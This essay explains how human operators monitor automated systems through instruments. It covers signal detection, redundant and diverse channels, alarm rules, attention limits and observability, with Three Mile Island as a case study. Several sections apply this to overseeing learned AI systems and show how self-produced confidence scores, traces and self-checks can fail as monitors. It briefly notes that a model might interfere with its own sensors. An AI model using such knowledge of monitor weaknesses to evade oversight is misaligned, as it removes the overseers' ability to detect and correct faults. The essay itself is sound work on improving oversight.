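# How human operators monitor learned systems through instruments, and whether extra sensor channels improve oversight

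## The operator, the instruments and the learned system

In human supervision of automated systems, an operator watches a machine or computer program that runs by itself and steps in when it behaves abnormally. Control-room staff at a power station, pilots flying on autopilot and engineers watching over software agents are all operators. They seldom observe the process directly. Nobody can look into a reactor core or watch a neural network compute, so operators rely on instruments such as gauges, alarms, camera views and logs. When a fault goes unnoticed, people often propose adding another instrument. Whether that would help depends a good deal on why nobody noticed the fault.

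### The operator's task

Control engineers call the operator's task supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run under automatic control. Typically, a computer reads the sensors, compares the readings with a target and moves the valves or motors, while the person sets the starting conditions, watches and occasionally makes adjustments. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Monitoring and diagnosis depend most on instruments.

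In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers often give operators an impossible monitoring task. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display, so an automatic alarm has to catch the rare faults, and then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. A deeper problem is that the operator cannot check in real time whether the automatic controller is following its rules, because the owners installed it to do the job better than a person, using more information and working faster. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak for the job in the first place, it is unclear what the operator should judge by. The half-hour limit comes from vigilance experiments, but Bainbridge offers no measurements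 for the second problem, which is an argument about the structure of the task.

### The path of a reading

A channel is one complete path from a measurement to something the operator can see or hear. The measurement might be the temperature of a liquid in a reaction vessel at a chemical plant.

The path begins at a sensor, here a thermocouple, which is a junction of two metals whose voltage varies with temperature. It sits in a metal sleeve in the vessel wall and, strictly speaking, measures only its own temperature. If residue coats the sleeve, the reading lags behind the liquid's temperature. If the liquid level drops below the sleeve, the reading reflects the vapour's temperature instead. The voltage also drifts as the metals age.

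A small device converts the voltage into a current, commonly between 4 and 20 milliamperes, which a cable carries to the control room. The scale starts at 4 rather than 0 so that operators can tell a cut cable, which carries no current, from a cold vessel. Digital links need a similar safeguard, such as a time stamp, because a stalled link can leave the last good value on the screen for hours.

A computer then processes the signal by converting the current into degrees, smoothing out the flicker and comparing the result with set limits. A wrong calibration constant shifts every reading, and heavy smoothing can erase a short spike. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which Bainbridge calls camouflage. Suppose the vessel's cooling pipes are slowly clogging. The controller opens the coolant valve a little further each hour and keeps the temperature on target until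 the valve is fully open, after which the temperature rises out of control. The temperature channel works correctly throughout, but the evidence of the clogging is in the valve position.

Problems can also arise at the display. The reading may be on a screen page that the operator does not have open. A lamp may show only that the computer sent a command to a valve, not that the valve moved, as happened at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979. Some plants try to keep operators attentive by making them log readings by hand, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

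Last, the operator has to interpret the reading, which requires knowing what it should be at that moment. In a batch process, ninety degrees may be right after forty minutes but dangerous after ten, so the operator needs special training or a display that shows the target alongside the measurement.

### Duplicate channels, diverse channels and wider range

A duplicate channel measures the same quantity in the same way as an existing one, like a second identical thermometer on the same refrigerator shelf. If the battery in one thermometer dies, the other still works. If the two disagree, the owner learns that something is wrong, but not which thermometer to believe. Duplication does not protect against a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several channels wrong at the same time. If both thermometers sit in the draught from the freezer vent, both read too cold, and the owner is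 wrongly reassured because they agree.

A diverse channel measures a different quantity, or the same quantity by a different method. A driver who distrusts the fuel gauge can check the trip counter, which shows the distance since the last fill-up and is unaffected by a stuck float in the tank. However, the driver has to convert distance into fuel, and a heavy load can make the two readings inconsistent when neither instrument has failed. Bainbridge endorses an industrial version, in which direct wiring carries the main process readings and software displays supply the detail, so that operators still have the main readings when the computer displays fail.

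An instrument's range is the span of values it can show, and the instrument is off scale when a value falls outside that span. A bathroom scale that stops at 130 kilograms gives the same reading at 170 as at 140, so a person who lost those 30 kilograms would see no change. A scale that goes up to 200 would show the loss. However, the wider range doesn't provide an independent check on the reading, and a worn spring would still make it just as inaccurate.

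How much a second channel adds depends on how far its errors are independent of the first one's, a relation that has exact formulas.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Even a channel that works properly gives uncertain evidence. Temperatures vary when nothing is wrong, and real faults can start small, so the operator has to decide how much deviation to act on. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology and statistics, has terms for describing this decision. A hit is a fault the operator notices, a miss is one the operator does not notice, and a false alarm is a report of a fault where there is none. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart normal and faulty states lie in the evidence, in units of the evidence's random variation. The criterion is how much evidence the operator, or an automatic alarm, requires before reporting a fault.

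An operator's sensitivity (d′) is easy to confuse with their criterion for reporting a fault. Imagine two operators who both have a d′ of 2, which means they can tell faults from normal running equally well. One sets the criterion midway between the normal and the faulty state, and catches 84% of faults while raising a false alarm in 16% of normal cases. The other reports faults more readily, and catches 98% of them while raising a false alarm in half of normal cases. The second operator looks far better if we count hits, but worse if we count correct decisions, with 74% correct against 84% when faults and normal cases are equally common. Similarly, if hits go up when a new instrument is tested, the instrument may have improved the evidence, or it may only have made people more willing to report faults.

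Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, raise this problem for the vigilance research behind the half-hour limit. Detection rates do fall during a long watch. Lower sensitivity should reduce hits and raise false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion should reduce both. In the classic experiments, false alarms were so rare from the start that nobody can tell which happened, so the decline may not be due to fading attention. An operator who has seen nothing wrong for hours may have come to demand more evidence before reporting a problem, and a clearer display would not necessarily change that. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same terms to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI.

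### Three preconditions for monitoring

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection and names three preconditions for it. One of its examples is an AI tool that examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability.

- **The information is available.** Signs of trouble have to be within the operator's reach, and early enough to act on. Monitoring suffers when the signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. The radiologist may see the probability for one patient while the tool's recent error rate sits in a database that only the hospital's safety officer opens.
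- **The operator detects it.** The radiologist has to notice the sign and tell it apart from everything else on the screen. Poor layout, too little time, weak motivation and lack of training all get in the way.
- **The operator interprets it correctly.** The radiologist has to weigh the signs together and judge how likely and how serious an error is. Prior beliefs affect that judgement, as does the perceived cost of intervening. Clear standards for what counts as a problem help, and so does feedback on past decisions.

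An extra channel directly affects only the first of these, by making more information available. Whether anyone notices or understands that information depends on other things. More channels can even make detection harder, because each new item competes with the rest for attention. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses operators more than it helps them. Interpretation also gets harder when two channels disagree and the operator must work out why. If the chemical plant's operator could plainly see the temperature and thought it was normal, a second thermometer showing the same number would not have helped.

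The framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried it out by documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which suggests that it can organise very different cases. The exercise did not test whether people catch more faults when the preconditions are met. The availability condition hardly needs testing, since an operator cannot notice information that no channel carries.

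### What changes when the system is learned

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include image classifiers, language models and the driving software in many autonomous cars. Most research on human supervision of machines predates learned systems and concerns machines that engineers programmed.

A programmed controller has a written target and tolerance, which a display can show beside the reading. A learned system often has no written specification of normal behaviour. Its developers have training examples and test scores, but these don't establish what the system should do in the case the operator is looking at. It is also often not possible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law. Some fixed rules still apply to learned systems, such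 as the rule that a self-driving car must stop at a red light. Gaube and colleagues list violations of such rules among the useful warning signs, along with outputs whose overall pattern differs from what developers expected.

Errors can also look plausible. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, as a broken sensor often does when its reading jumps to the end of the scale. When a language model marks an exam wrongly, the mark looks like any other. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists a sample solution and 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 exam answers, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, found this ineffective and frustrating, and afterwards asked for insight into the model's abilities and how it reached its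 decisions. The workshops were meant to improve interface design, not to measure how many errors people caught, but they illustrate the problem that when a fault is invisible in the output, the operator can find it only by redoing the work. Bainbridge had already described a 1980 experiment in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

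A model's behaviour can also change over time. An unchanged model can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients, which engineers call model drift. Errors can also turn up in new places after the developer retrains the model. In either case, the operator's sense of what is normal, built up over months, goes out of date without any warning on the screen. Gaube and colleagues point out that some of these changes are visible only in aggregate. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time is unlikely to notice a small rise in the miss rate, but a safety officer with a year of records might.

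*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, guard against relying on it too readily, and override or stop the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

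Learned systems bring new channels. A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an output is to be right, like the probability on the head scan. An explanation is an account of what influenced the output, such as the highlighted region. A trace records an AI agent's steps, tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and stated reasons. Many language models also produce written reasoning, in which they work through a problem before answering. Internal activations are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, which researchers can record as it runs.

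Unlike a thermocouple, most of these channels are produced by the system the operator is checking. A single flaw in training can therefore cause both a wrong answer and a high confidence score for it, which is a common-cause failure. Gaube and colleagues therefore count only valid confidence estimates as evidence, and they caution that explanations do not guarantee real understanding. Activations do not depend on what the model reports about itself, but they are very large sets of unlabelled numbers. Interpreting them requires another tool, often a learned one, which can also fail.

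## What an extra channel can add in theory

The value of a new channel depends on how sensitive it is and how its errors relate to those of the existing channels, whether it comes from a thermocouple or a neural network's activations. The channel also takes up the operator's time, and it may not respond to the fault in question. Statisticians, engineers and psychologists expressed each of these points mathematically during the twentieth century, largely for radar and aircraft.

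### Averaging several channels

Suppose that N channels all respond to the same fault, and that the fault raises every reading by d′ standard deviations of that channel's random error. (The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their average.) Averaging the channels leaves the shift at d′, since they all move together, but the random errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the average scatters only 1/√N as widely as a single reading, so the combined sensitivity is

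d′ × √N

Four channels, each with a d′ of 1, therefore give a combined d′ of 2. An operator who sets the criterion midway between normal and faulty would catch 69% of faults with one channel and 84% with the average of four. False alarms would fall from 31% to 16%.

Duplicate channels rarely have independent errors, because they share a location, a power supply or a method of measurement. The correlation ρ expresses how much they share, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If every pair of channels correlates by ρ, the shared part of the error survives the averaging, and the combined sensitivity becomes

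d′ × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

At ρ = 0.5, the four channels give a combined d′ of 1.26. Adding more channels raises this toward a limit of d′/√ρ, which is 1.41 here. Two channels with fully independent errors also reach 1.41, so adding one good independent channel can help as much as adding an unlimited number of channels with correlated errors.

A diverse channel can be useful even if it is less sensitive than the original. When errors are independent, the squares of the d′ values add up, so channels with d′ values of 1 and 0.5 have a combined d′ of √1.25, or about 1.12. If the second channel is instead a duplicate with a d′ of 1 and its errors correlate with the original's at 0.8, the combined d′ is only about 1.05.

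A channel that doesn't respond to the fault can also help. Suppose the weather causes most of the random variation in a chemical vessel's temperature. An outdoor thermometer doesn't respond to faults in the vessel, but a computer can use it to subtract the weather's effect from the vessel's reading. If the two readings correlate by 0.8, sensitivity rises from 1 to 1.67. The ceiling of d′/√ρ does not apply here because it holds only for equally good channels.

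These formulas assume that errors follow a bell curve, that the fault always has the same known effect, and that whoever combines the readings gives each one the right weight. *Signal detection under multiple observations* (Hussain and Bennett, 2026) discusses a case where the √N rule fails because the signal is selected at random from several possibilities at the first observation and then stays the same. Many real faults follow this pattern. An operator does not know in advance which pump will fail, but after one fails, later readings reflect a fault in that same pump.

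People can also break the independence assumption themselves. Gai (1975), in *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, found that people who judged a series of related observations strongly tended to repeat their last decision, even when it was wrong. Four looks by such a person give less information than four independent looks, however good the instrument is. Asking a language model to check its own work several times has the same problem, because the checks come from the same training and their errors probably correlate. If the correlation were 0.8, even unlimited checks would raise sensitivity by at most 12% over a single check.

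### Alarm rules

Most alarm systems give each channel its own limit instead of averaging the channels, and a rule determines how many channels must cross their limits before the alarm sounds.

The simplest rule is to sound the alarm when any one channel signals a fault. If each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among N channels is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 9.6% for 10 channels and about 39% for 50. Lowering each channel's false-alarm rate to 0.02% brings the total for 50 channels back down to 1%, but each channel then detects fewer faults. A channel with a d′ of 3 would detect about 30% of the faults it is meant to detect, down from 75%.

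Another common rule is a two-of-three vote. Suppose each channel catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of normal checks. All three channels catch the fault 72.9% of the time (0.9³), and exactly two do 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the vote catches 97.2% of faults. By the same calculation, it gives a false alarm in 0.7% of normal checks.

How much operators can trust an alarm also depends on how common faults are. If one check in 1,000 has a fault, then 100,000 checks include 100 with faults and 99,900 without. A single channel produces 90 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are real. The vote produces 97 real alarms and 724 false ones, so about 12% of its alarms are real. The table compares the possible rules for three such channels.

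| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms in normal checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% | 85% |

When faults are rare, even a very sensitive detector can give mostly false alarms. Parasuraman and Hancock work through an example in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). A collision warning for cars has a d′ of 5, catches 99.2% of impending collisions and gives false alarms in 0.5% of other events. If one event in 1,000 is an impending collision, only one alarm in six is real. If one event in 10,000 is, only one alarm in 50 is real. Parasuraman and Hancock recommend that designers first decide what share of alarms must be real for drivers to keep paying attention, then set the alarm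 criterion to achieve that share. With one impending collision per 1,000 events, a criterion strict enough to make four alarms in five real would still catch 93% of the collisions.

Voting discards information because it ignores how far each reading lies from its limit. With three independent channels, each with a d′ of 1 and a limit midway between normal and faulty, a majority vote catches 77% of faults, while averaging the readings catches 81%. Voting also works worse when channels give false alarms at the same time. Suppose a shared disturbance trips all three channels in 1% of normal checks, while each channel's overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The vote's false-alarm rate then doubles to about 1.5%, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 12% to 6%.

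Designers create a more serious problem if they put diverse channels to a vote. In the vessel whose cooling pipes are slowly clogging, the controller keeps the temperature on target, so two thermometers read normal and only the valve position shows the fault. A two-of-three rule would suppress that signal. Voting suits duplicate channels because they should agree, but a diverse channel generally needs its own alarm, with a criterion strict enough to keep false alarms tolerable.

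### Common-cause failures

Multiplying the miss rates of redundant channels overstates their benefit if some faults can disable all the channels at once. If ten channels each miss 10% of faults independently, all ten miss the same fault only once in ten billion faults. But if 1% of faults disable all ten, for instance by cutting a shared power supply, the joint miss rate is about 1%, a hundred million times higher.

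This also limits what further duplicates can do. Suppose that each channel still misses 10% of faults in total, including the 1% that blind them all. Two channels would both miss 1.8% of faults, three would all miss 1.1%, and ten would all miss 1.0%, so duplicates beyond the third add almost nothing. Adding a diverse channel that the common cause does not affect would cut the joint miss rate of three duplicates from 1.1% to about 0.5%, even if that channel missed half of all faults.

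Testing cannot easily rule out a common cause. If a set of channels goes through n faults without a joint miss, where every channel misses the same fault, we can be 95% confident only that the joint miss rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 faults, and supporting a rate below one in ten billion takes about 30 billion. Nobody has seen that many faults, so anyone who quotes such a low rate is assuming that the channels fail independently.

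For a learned system, the common cause may be a gap in the training data, which can make both an answer and its confidence score wrong. An operator who rechecks only low-confidence answers would then miss the error. A second model trained on the same data may be wrong in the same cases.

### The cost in attention

An automatic alarm can watch every channel continuously, but a person can look at only one gauge at a time. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Senders worked out how much of an operator's time a panel of gauges takes up. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, start from a theorem by the mathematician Claude Shannon. If a signal contains no frequencies above W cycles per second, which is its bandwidth, then 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. A fast-moving pointer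 therefore needs more frequent looks than a slow one. If each look lasts D seconds, the share of the operator's time that a gauge takes up is

2W × D

An operator must look every ten seconds at a gauge with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, whose fastest fluctuation takes 20 seconds. If each look takes 0.8 seconds, the gauge takes up 8% of the operator's time. Eight such gauges take up 64%, and thirteen would take up 104%. Senders and colleagues suggest that designers use this calculation to decide whether a panel has room for another instrument.

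The more precisely an operator has to read a gauge, the longer each look takes. In the model, D = K × log₂(A/E) + C, where D is the length of a look, A is the size of the signal's swings, E is the error the operator can accept, K is the time needed per bit of information, and C is the fixed time for moving and settling the eyes. Halving the acceptable error or doubling the swings adds K seconds to every look. Widening an instrument's range can therefore lengthen looks, if the signal uses the extra range and the acceptable error stays the same.

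An operator can miss events well before the load reaches 100%, because one gauge may need a look while the operator is reading another. Senders and colleagues therefore treat the gauges as a queue waiting for attention. If the gauges need looks at random moments, the standard single-queue formula gives an average wait of 0.7 seconds with eight gauges, 2.9 seconds with eleven and 9.6 seconds with twelve. Using sound as well as sight does not necessarily remove the limit. Senders and colleagues cite earlier findings that extra sensory channels did not greatly increase the total information people could process, although they did reduce missed signals in vigilance tasks.

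Senders and colleagues point out that real observers usually just check whether a reading is within limits, so the assumption that operators want to reconstruct the signal is mostly wrong. They can wait longer before the next look if the last reading was far from the limit. Suppose that departures from a gauge's average typically shrink by about 63% every 60 seconds, that its limit lies two standard deviations above the average, and that the operator accepts a 1% chance of finding it over the limit at the next look. By the report's formula for conditional sampling, the operator can wait 40 seconds after an average reading, but only 8 seconds after a reading halfway to the limit. *Some New Control Theoretic Models for Human Operator Display Monitoring* (Kleinman and Curry, 1977) models one operator who samples instruments to detect failures quickly and another who samples them to reconstruct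 the system's state.

Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, conclude that people do look at gauges at a rate that rises linearly with bandwidth. In *Visual sampling processes revisited*, 86 people watched videos of six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The results were close to Senders's, but people did not look at regular intervals, and how likely they were to look at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed. *Expectancy or salience* found that attention also depends on how much a dial stands out (its salience), which the 2W rule leaves out.

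The rule is a fair guide to how people divide their attention among moving gauges, but only a rough guide to their total load, because someone who only checks limits may need much less time than it predicts. It also assigns almost no looks to a gauge that hardly ever moves, though that gauge may be the one that would show a rare fault.

An AI agent's trace is harder to sample than a gauge. An operator who sees two readings of a slowly changing temperature can estimate the values in between, but a skipped line in a trace could contain any command. The basic workload calculation still applies. If five agents each produce a minute's worth of reading every four minutes, reading it all would take 125% of the operator's time.

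### Comparing readings with expectations

*A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks* (Gai and Curry, 1976) describes the operator as someone who detects differences between expected and observed readings. Gai's thesis explains the model's two stages in detail.

The first stage is a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next reading from a mathematical model of the process and the readings so far. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. While the process is normal and the filter's model is correct, the residuals scatter randomly around zero, but after a failure their average shifts.

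In the second stage, the operator adds up the residuals. One large residual may be due to chance, but a long run of small ones in the same direction probably isn't. If r is the latest residual in standard deviations and s is the running sum, then after each reading

new s = the larger of 0 and (old s + r − b)

where b is half the size of the failure that the operator is watching for. The operator reports a failure when s passes a threshold. Resetting negative sums to zero matters because a long normal period would otherwise build up a large negative total, which a failure would have to cancel before anyone noticed it. A second sum watches for shifts in the opposite direction.

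For example, with b set to 0.5 and the threshold to 5, a failure that shifts the residuals by two standard deviations takes about four readings to detect. A shift of one standard deviation takes about ten, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 38. If nothing is wrong, a false alarm occurs about once every 465 readings.

Gai first assumed that people respond to the size of the latest residual, but its value when they pressed the button was not distinctive, which suggested a running sum instead. In the experiment, two graduate students watched a fluctuating bar on a screen and reported when its average position shifted. They took 21 and 17 seconds on average to notice the smallest of four shifts, and 4.2 and 3.1 seconds to notice the largest. *An experimental analysis of human monitoring behavior in multivariable failure detection tasks* tested a model of the same type with varying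 numbers of displays and reports good overall agreement. Unlike operators who wait months for a rare fault, Gai's students had watched the normal process until they felt familiar with it, and they knew that every trial contained a failure.

The filter needs the equations of the normal process and the size of its usual disturbances, but only a reasonable guess at the size of the failure. If the operator expects a value that is half a standard deviation too low, however, the running sum grows just as it would after a real failure of that size, and a false alarm occurs about every 38 readings. Gawron (2019) reports in *Is Something Wrong?* that Curry and Gai attributed errors in handling failures partly to operators' mental models that did not match reality.

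A learned system often comes without any such model of its normal behaviour. Its owner can build a statistical one from past records, and this may work for aggregate figures, such as the share of scans that a medical AI flags each week. It is less useful for a single output, because a radiologist who knows how often the AI flags scans still can't tell whether it should have flagged this one. If the system had a fault throughout the recorded period, the fault becomes part of what counts as normal.

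A further problem is that a Kalman filter constantly updates its expectation, so after a lasting failure its predictions move part of the way towards the faulty readings. For a process with one variable, the thesis's equations imply that the average residual eventually shrinks to a fraction a/(a + K) of the failure's size, where a is the rate at which the process normally returns to its set value and K is the weight the filter gives to new readings. If a and K are equal, half the shift remains visible in the residuals. If the process has no set value to return to, a is zero and the shift eventually disappears from them. Monitoring a learned system may come close to this last case if the system's behaviour changes with every retraining and the monitoring tool updates its baseline to match.

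### States that give identical readings

Averaging and waiting do not help if a normal state and a faulty one produce the same readings. Control engineers call a system observable if its readings over time are enough to determine its internal state. Gai's filter relies on this property to settle to a steady accuracy.

We can work out the speed of a car on a straight road from a record of its position, but we can't work out its position from a record of its speed alone, because a car that started a kilometre further along would give the same record. For a linear system, let F be the matrix that describes how the n state variables change, and H the matrix that turns them into readings. The system is observable if the rows of H, HF, HF² and so on up to HFⁿ⁻¹ include n independent rows. The car has two state variables, position and speed. A position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which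 are independent. A speed sensor gives (0, 1) and (0, 0), which include only one independent row.

If two states produce identical readings, the d′ between them is 0, and multiplying it by √N leaves it at 0. In the vessel with the clogging pipes, while the controller holds the temperature steady, a hundred thermometers would not distinguish a clear pipe from a half-blocked one, but a single channel showing the valve position would.

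A limited range merges states in a similar way, because every value beyond the end of the scale gives the same reading. An operator whose temperature gauge is off scale can still tell that the vessel is too hot, so a wider range would do little to help them notice the fault, but it would help them judge how serious the fault is and whether the remedy is working. However, a wider range can merge small differences. A digital channel with 1,024 steps can resolve about 0.15 degrees over a span of 150 degrees, but only about 1.5 degrees over a span of 1,500. A plant that needs both fine resolution and a wide range may need two instruments.

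The mathematical test requires a model of the system that engineers can analyse, which is rarely available for a large neural network, but the reasoning behind it still applies. If two versions of a language model give the same answers to every question in a test set and differ only on other questions, repeating the test cannot tell them apart. New questions might distinguish them, and a record of internal activations might too if the versions compute their answers differently. Like all these calculations, this assumes that neither version interferes with its own sensors.

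## Accident investigations: two reactors and an airliner

The formulas for combining channels don't describe how instruments go wrong in practice or how people interpret their readings. Investigators have reconstructed both almost minute by minute for a few accidents. In three of these, operators had plenty of channels and still misjudged the machine: at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, and on an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast in 2008.

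### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised water reactor. Its pumps pushed water through the core at a pressure high enough to prevent boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept that pressure steady. A relief valve on the tank opened if the pressure rose too high. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, the water in the reactor heated up, and the relief valve opened as it should. The reactor then shut down and the pressure dropped, but the valve stuck open. Reactor water escaped through it for two hours and 19 minutes, until an operator closed the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

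The control panel had a position light for the relief valve. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the light took its signal from the solenoid, the electromagnet that worked the valve. When the solenoid lost power, the panel indicated a closed valve. The light therefore showed the command, not the valve's position. It was correct whenever the valve moved as commanded, but it could not detect a stuck valve. Testing the lamp and its wiring would not have revealed this, because nothing in the channel was broken, and neither would years of correct readings. An AI agent's trace has the same weakness if it records the command to save a file and nobody checks the disk for the file.

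Other channels did respond to the leak. The stuck valve discharged into a drain tank inside the reactor building. About three minutes into the accident the tank's own relief valve opened, and at about 15 minutes its bursting disc gave way and the pressure in the building began to rise. A computer printout at 6:18 a.m. also showed the pipe downstream of the stuck valve at 109°C, against 88°C and 90°C for the pipes from two safety valves.

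Each of these signs had an innocent explanation. The operators had noticed the warm pipe and believed that the valve was leaking slightly. At 6 a.m. the station manager, a company vice-president and a representative of the reactor's manufacturer discussed the situation with the control room by telephone. They heard about the burst disc and the water on the floor, but neither surprised them, because both had happened before. Somebody asked about the block valve and was told, wrongly, that it was shut. When a plant runs with small defects, its staff learn to accept readings that would otherwise reveal a fault. In signal detection terms, the defects had made the normal state more like the faulty one, so the same pipe temperature was weaker evidence of a fault.

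When an operator finally closed the block valve, the pressure in the building fell at once, and over the next 41 minutes the reactor's pressure rose from 47 to 146 bar. Closing the valve was also the best test available, because it linked the leak to that valve more clearly than any passive reading had.

While the leak continued, a gauge that worked correctly did more harm than the misleading light. Operators had learned that in a loss of coolant, the pressure and the water level in the pressuriser both drop. This time the pressure fell while the level rose, and within six minutes the level gauge was off scale at the top. The level normally indicates how much water the whole system holds. But with a hole at the top of the pressuriser and steam forming elsewhere, water surged up into it while the whole system was emptying. The operators feared that the system was full of water, with no cushion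 of steam to absorb changes in pressure, so they cut back the emergency water supply and drained more water out. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded later that year that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The level gauge was a diverse channel because it measured something other than pressure. It was useful only while the pressuriser level tracked the total amount of water, which it did in normal running but not in this accident. More level gauges on the same tank would have confirmed the wrong conclusion. The operators did not know whether the water was boiling. They could in principle have worked this out from the pressure and temperature gauges, since the boiling point of water depends on pressure. However, the President's Commission pointed out that the panel showed the two readings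 separately and had no direct indication that together they meant steam.

### Alarms and the ends of scales

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* records that one of the operators, Craig Faust, later told investigators he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it was giving no useful information.

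The control room's layout made matters worse. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) built a full-size mock-up of the room from 280 photographs and had the crew on duty that night direct a walk-through of their first 150 minutes. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Some instruments relevant to the leak were on the back of the control panel. The operators had also made about 800 changes to the labels on the controls and displays. These problems concern the second precondition for monitoring, noticing an available sign, and an extra display would have been added to the same crowded panels.

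A computer recorded the alarms in the order they came, which should have let the staff reconstruct what had happened. *TMI-2*, Rempe and Knudson's 2013 review of the plant's instruments for the Idaho National Laboratory, describes how this record failed. The printer took 4.2 seconds per alarm, and alarms that arrived faster went into a memory with room for 1,365. A full memory took about 95 minutes to print, and at one point the printer was at least 161 minutes behind. At 167 minutes into the accident, the operators needed current information and could get it only by erasing the backlog, which destroyed the record of every alarm between minutes 74 and 167. By later estimates, the water sank below the top of the fuel between minutes 114 and 120, so the lost record covered the period when the core began to overheat.

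Sensors at the plant allowed about 3,000 different measurements, but much of the data was lost because readings fell outside limits preset for normal operation. Rempe and Knudson distinguish these limits from those of the sensors. For example, the thermocouples above the core could measure up to about 1,100°C, but the plant computer treated anything above 371°C as off scale, which excluded about two-thirds of the range. Widening the range would have required a change to the computer but no new sensors.

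The computer printed question marks both for such readings and for failed sensors, though the two called for opposite reactions. At 4:10 that afternoon a supervisor told the regulator that the core temperatures were unavailable, and that the question marks meant a malfunction of either the sensor or the computer point. The supervisor did not mention that excessive heat would also have produced them. A display that distinguished "too high to show" from "no valid signal" would have removed this ambiguity at almost no cost. The same ambiguity can arise in software that monitors learned systems, where a blank field may mean that a check found nothing, failed, or never ran.

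Two channels measured the reactor's pressure. The precise one covered 117 to 172 bar, and the pressure fell below that range within about two minutes. The other covered 0 to 172 bar, so the operators never lost the pressure reading altogether. For long stretches, though, the only record of the wide channel was a strip of paper that typically moved an inch an hour, which showed trends better than the timing of events.

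### The temperatures measured by hand

The plant measured the temperature of the water leaving the reactor in two large pipes called hot legs. By about 6:30 a.m. both gauges had gone off scale at 327°C. At the pressure then, about 48 bar, water boils well below that temperature, so the pipes held steam heated well above the boiling point. Only uncovered fuel could have heated it that much.

The staff suspected the instruments. At 8:22 a.m., technicians disconnected the leads of one hot-leg sensor and read 387°C directly. Nobody believed the figure at first because it was so high and lay outside the calibrated range. The staff then attached other measuring equipment to the reactor protection system's sensors. The new readings confirmed temperatures between about 370°C and 430°C, and the staff accepted them.

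This is close to a natural test of a wider instrument range. Several senior people now had a correct reading that they believed. Michael Ross, one of the supervisors, recalled an agreement that the pipes were too hot for the pressure, but he did not connect this with a shortage of water. Gary Miller, the station manager, knew the temperatures and discussed steam with others but, by his own account, did not link them to an uncovered core. The investigators of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission conclude that nobody on site understood the significance of superheated steam that day. The wider range made the readings available and the staff noticed them, but they did not work out what the readings meant.

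Miller also asked for a check of the thermocouples above the core. Between 8 and 9 a.m., Ivan Porter, an instrument engineer, and four technicians went to the room beneath the control room where the cables came in and began reading the sensors one by one with a voltmeter. The readings ranged from 27°C to 1,438°C, which led some of the technicians to conclude that the core might be uncovered.

Porter returned upstairs after the first few readings and told Miller that some were above 1,100°C, some were low and some sensors gave no reading. He thought the thermocouples might be damaged, and did not pass on the technicians' worry. Miller recalled five readings that varied wildly. The technicians then took a complete set, but neither Miller nor the other senior staff knew of it that day. Miller already believed from the hot-leg temperatures that the core was hot, and saw no further use for the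 thermocouples.

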